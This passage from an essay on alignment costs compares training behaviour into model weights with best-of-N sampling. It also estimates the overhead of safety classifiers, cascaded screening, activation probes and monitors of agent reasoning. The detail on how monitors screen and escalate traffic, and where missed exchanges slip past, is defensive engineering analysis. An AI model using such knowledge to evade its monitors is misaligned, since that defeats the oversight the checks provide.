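"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" concludes that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. A service with 10 million queries a day would reach a billion in 100 days. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer can match the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model, and takes 17% less compute overall if the developer expects 2 trillion tokens of use. At the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data saves 28%.

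### Where these results stop applying to alignment

Alignment training takes so much less compute than pretraining that distilling best-of-16 recovers its compute after 86,000 queries. The figure of a billion requests reflects pretraining compute, so it doesn't apply to alignment training.

Giving a smaller model more training can work here too, at least for narrow tasks. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter Llama with the prompt trained into its weights scored 76.3% on medical questions and 83.1% on the safety task. The 8-billion-parameter version with the prompt in its context scored 72.2% and 75.3%. The smaller model uses less than half as much compute per token, so it also saves compute on the ordinary answer, which prompt caching can't do.

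Epoch AI's rule fits alignment less well. It assumes that more training always reduces inference by some factor, so neither share reaches zero, but distillation can remove the extra samples completely. In the table of mixtures, the option that uses the least compute puts none of the extra compute into training at 10,000 queries and all of it at a million. The rule suggests a nearly even split in between, like the mixture at about 183,000 queries, which uses 50,000 PFLOP each for training and extra samples.

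A more serious problem is that alignment training can stop helping. Sardana and colleagues pretrained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling, though more slowly than the usual formula predicts. But too much training against a reward model leads to over-optimization. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, MT-Bench scores for SPPO and the J-BOND variant fell between the first and third rounds. Epoch AI acknowledges that the tradeoffs it describes may eventually reach a limit, and in alignment training that can happen after a few tens of thousands of prompts.

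Spending the money on more samples doesn't solve this, because best-of-N relies on the same reward model and can also over-optimize. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N is optimal for win rate under mild conditions on the two models, but only with a well-chosen N.

Choosing a good N is harder when the developer combines training and sampling. If quality peaks at best-of-16, distilling best-of-16 and then still running best-of-16 would amount to best-of-256, well past the peak. The developer would use 1.31 PFLOP per query and get worse answers. After distillation, the developer should lower N, and any remaining budget would be better spent on improving the reward model.

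## Why busy assistants train behavior in, and what they still pay for per query

At a billion queries a day, best-of-16 would add about $1.6 billion a year to the running example's costs. A service that busy could recover the $1 million cost of a training project within hours. Large developers put most of an assistant's behavior into the weights, according to their own documents, but they also pay for safety checks while the model is in service.

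### What the developers document

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to reason before they answer, and that this reasoning helps them follow the company's guidelines. For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls model alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behavior. It credits changes to both the pretraining data and the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, so not all of the behavior comes from post-training.

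Anthropic also trains behavior into its models. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of training Claude to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that the company confirmed using a 14,000-token description of Claude's character in supervised learning. Putting a text that long in the prompt would add about 2 PFLOP per query in the running example, as much compute as 14 ordinary answers. Even with caching, it would add 0.037 PFLOP, about a quarter of an ordinary answer.

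OpenAI sells extra computation per query as GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with parallel test-time compute. This generally means that the model works on several attempts at once. At launch, Pro cost six times as much per token as the standard version. OpenAI generally treats the standard version's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, which suggests that the aligned behavior comes mainly from the weights the two versions share and that the extra attempts are for harder tasks.

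Some rules stay in the prompt. For example, when GPT-5.5 operates a computer, the system message specifies when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI trained the model to follow such rules in general, so the company can change a particular rule by editing the message.

The reasons given in the documents for these choices are mostly quality and flexibility. OpenAI says reasoning gives more helpful answers and makes its safety rules harder to bypass. Busy services probably also train behavior in to save money, which is a strong inference from the break-even figures. It is also unclear from the documents whether the standard tiers sometimes sample several answers to a hard query.

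### What it costs to check every query

A safety check usually takes much less computation than best-of-N because the policy model still writes only one answer. A second model, the classifier, reads the query, the answer or both and decides whether the system should block the exchange. In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads all 1,000 tokens adds 0.016 PFLOP, or 11% of an ordinary answer. A classifier as large as the policy model would double the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about checking all of a model's traffic with a second model of comparable capability.

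The overheads that developers have reported are between these two:

- Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, say that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter queries to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises inference costs by about 25%.
- Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on examples generated from written rules, raised compute costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.
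- OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning, in which a model reads a policy and works out whether a text breaks it, took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

OpenAI's figure is a share of total compute, while the other two are additions to the model's own compute. If safety reasoning takes 16% of the total and everything else 84%, the addition is 16/84, or 19%. OpenAI's figure is also a maximum. The company often launches with strict policies and a lot of compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

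The table applies these percentages to the running example at a billion queries a day, 20% utilization and $2.35 per GPU-hour. An ordinary answer then costs about 0.046 cents. The last row shows Anthropic's newer system, described below.

| Recurring cost | Added to an ordinary answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 936% | $1.6 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter | 25% | $42 million |
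| First Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | $40 million |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, at most | 19% | $32 million |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | about 1% | $1.7 million |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic or OpenAI spends. They show why a company running a busy service might pay for a check on every query but not for 15 extra answers to each one, and why it would still want to reduce the cost of a check that adds 25% to its costs.

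### Screening cheaply first

Most queries are harmless, and a cheap classifier can recognize many of them. In a cascade, the cheap classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate, more expensive check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the average cost as

cost per query = screening cost + share escalated × cost of the expensive check

They count only harmless queries in the escalated share, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

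Suppose the developer in the running example wants to catch dangerous medical advice. A 1-billion-parameter classifier screens each exchange for 0.002 PFLOP. If it flags one, a 70-billion-parameter safety reasoner reads the exchange and 500 tokens of rules, then writes 200 tokens of reasoning. That makes 1,700 tokens, or 0.238 PFLOP. The warfarin question would go to the reasoner, and a request for a poem would not. If the classifier escalates 5% of exchanges, the average cost is

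0.002 + 0.05 × 0.238 = 0.014 PFLOP

This is about 10% of an ordinary answer. Running the reasoner on everything would add 170%.

| Share escalated | Added PFLOP per query | Compared with an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no screening | 0.238 | 170% |
| 20% | 0.050 | 35% |
| 5% | 0.014 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.004 | 3% |

The lightweight classifier can flag many harmless exchanges, because a false alarm leads to one more check rather than a refusal. But a harmful exchange that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoner. The developer therefore has to set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges, which sends a larger share of traffic to the reasoner.

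OpenAI uses this design for GPT-5.5. A fast classifier flags exchanges about cybersecurity, and a safety reasoner then examines them. OpenAI has described similar screening for biology and self-harm. It also runs some safety reasoning asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the result. This doesn't by itself reduce the computation, although an operator might be able to run delayed checks on otherwise idle chips.

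Screening accounts for most of the cost of Anthropic's cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first classifier that screens every exchange and escalates about 10% of them to a second, which costs about three times as much to run. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the formula gives 0.33 for screening and 0.10 for escalation. Screening is therefore 77% of the total, which matches the share the paper reports. Escalating fewer exchanges could save at most the other 23%, so any large saving had to come from cheaper screening.

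### Reusing the model's own activations

The policy model has already processed the query by the time it starts its answer. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe reuses these activations, so it doesn't have to process the text again from the beginning as a separate classifier does. It multiplies each activation by a trained weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks.

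Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the computation for a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. In the running example, a probe on all 80 layers would use about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as an ordinary answer.

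One odd word can score high by chance, so the probe is trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens. In deployment, the system uses a running average, so it stores only one number between tokens.

Their final system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. Screening now takes almost no compute, so the formula gives 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches the one they measured.

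| Anthropic's system | Share sent to the expensive check | Compute relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for query and answer | All | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | All | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

The last system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the second. Cascades and probes account for only part of that reduction, since a newer version of the compute-heavy classifier already used a third of the computation of the older one.

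The 3.5% is relative to the older classifiers' computation, not the assistant's. Anthropic puts the absolute overhead at roughly 1% extra computation if the system runs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The two figures agree fairly well, since 3.5% of the older classifiers' 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a smaller assistant, because the Haiku-based classifier needs the same computation whichever model it guards. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes for other topics would add very little computation themselves, but each topic would send more exchanges to the more computationally intensive check.

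Google has also deployed probes with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the rest of the queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check. In tests on cybersecurity queries, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

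They also report good results from sending 8% of queries to Flash. If every query took the same amount of computation to check, that would use about a twelfth of the computation, not a fiftieth. The two figures may describe different settings, or the cascade may have sent mostly short queries to Flash. Some test prompts were around a million tokens long, so a few could account for much of the computation needed to check every query.

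A developer can also reuse most of the model and retrain only its last layer as a classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this detected harmful requests slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% overhead. They give illustrative overheads of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a probe, since the real figures depend on confidential details of the model.

Probes and retrained layers bring back some fixed cost because they depend on one model's activations, so the developer has to train new ones for each new version. A separate classifier reads text, so it can carry over between versions. Training is usually cheap, but Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long texts was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. They avoided this by designing probes that learned from short texts and still worked on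 long ones.

### Why these checks stay outside the weights

When a check costs only 1%, replacing it with training saves little. In the running example, the check costs about $4,600 a day at a billion queries. A $1 million project that made it unnecessary would take 216 days to pay for itself, longer than GPT-5.5 lasted in ChatGPT. If the same project replaced a 25% check, it would pay for itself in less than nine days. Both estimates assume that the trained model would be just as safe without the check.

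Developers can also change written rules faster than they can retrain a model. OpenAI says its internal Safety Reasoner lets it update a policy in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier. The Safety Reasoner reads the policy when it checks a text, so OpenAI can change the policy by editing a document. Anthropic trains its classifiers, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind the first version, says that when a new threat appears, the developer can revise the written rules and generate new training examples from them without retraining the assistant.

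The choice between training and inference therefore applies to the check too. A check that reads the policy each time is flexible but takes more computation. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its open safety reasoners. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested safety reasoners on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every judgment was right. The internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the two open versions scored 46.3% and 43.6%.

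Suppose the developer in the running example could replace the 70-billion-parameter reasoner with a trained 8-billion-parameter classifier. Each expensive check would take 0.016 PFLOP instead of 0.238, saving about 0.073 cents. If 20,000 labeled examples cost $20,000, they would pay for themselves after 27 million checks, not counting staff and testing. With 5% of exchanges escalated, a service with a billion queries a day would reach that number in about 13 hours, but one with a million a day would need a year and a half. If the policy changed every month, the smaller service would do better to keep the reasoner.

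A separate system can also catch mistakes the model makes. Based on earlier traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy if the model's training were the only safeguard. At a billion turns a day, that would be 560,000 turns. A check that caught 90% of them would leave 56,000.

The second system helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less about which exchanges were harmful than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar mixture of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of misuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's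 activations.

Training the check into the policy model also has drawbacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues list possible side effects on the model's performance, less flexibility to fix problems later, and a more complicated training process. With a separate classifier, the developer can correct a safety rule without retesting everything else the assistant does.

Better training could reduce the share escalated in the formula, even to zero, but the screening cost would stay the same. OpenAI wants future models to be aligned well enough that its monitoring for unauthorized actions never has to intervene, but it would still have to run the monitor to know whether it had met that goal.

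### Reasoning about rules before answering

OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies during training, and the models then reason about those policies before they answer. The company calls this deliberative alignment. For the warfarin question, a model might recall a rule about medical risks, note that ibuprofen can cause bleeding and decide to put the warning first. OpenAI pays once to teach the model the rules and again with each query for the tokens the model writes while applying them.

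In the running example, 100 tokens of safety reasoning add 0.014 PFLOP, or 10% of the compute for an ordinary answer. At a billion queries a day, that would cost about $17 million a year at 20% utilization and twice as much at 10%. Training the rules into the model also removes the need to include them in the prompt, though prompt caching makes that saving small.

The cost per query falls if the model reasons about safety only when it needs to. If 5% of queries each get 300 tokens of safety reasoning and the rest get none, the average is 15 tokens, or 1.5% of an ordinary answer. This works like a cascade in which the model screens its own queries. If it writes even a short safety note before every poem and recipe, every query costs more.

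It is hard to say how much of the cost of a real model's reasoning to attribute to safety, because the same text also helps it solve the user's problem. To avoid that cost, a developer could train the model to give the final answers without the reasoning, as context distillation does with the scratchpad. But OpenAI says that deliberative alignment made its reasoning models safer in several respects than earlier models that didn't reason, so removing the reasoning might lower the quality of the answers.

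Long reasoning can also increase the compute needed for monitoring. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's reasoning and actions whenever outside users have it use tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost". The coding agent from the section on query volume builds up about 110,000 tokens over 50 steps. An 8-billion-parameter monitor that read each token once would use 1.8 PFLOP, as much as 13 ordinary answers, but only about 11% of what the 70-billion-parameter policy model would use to process the same tokens once.
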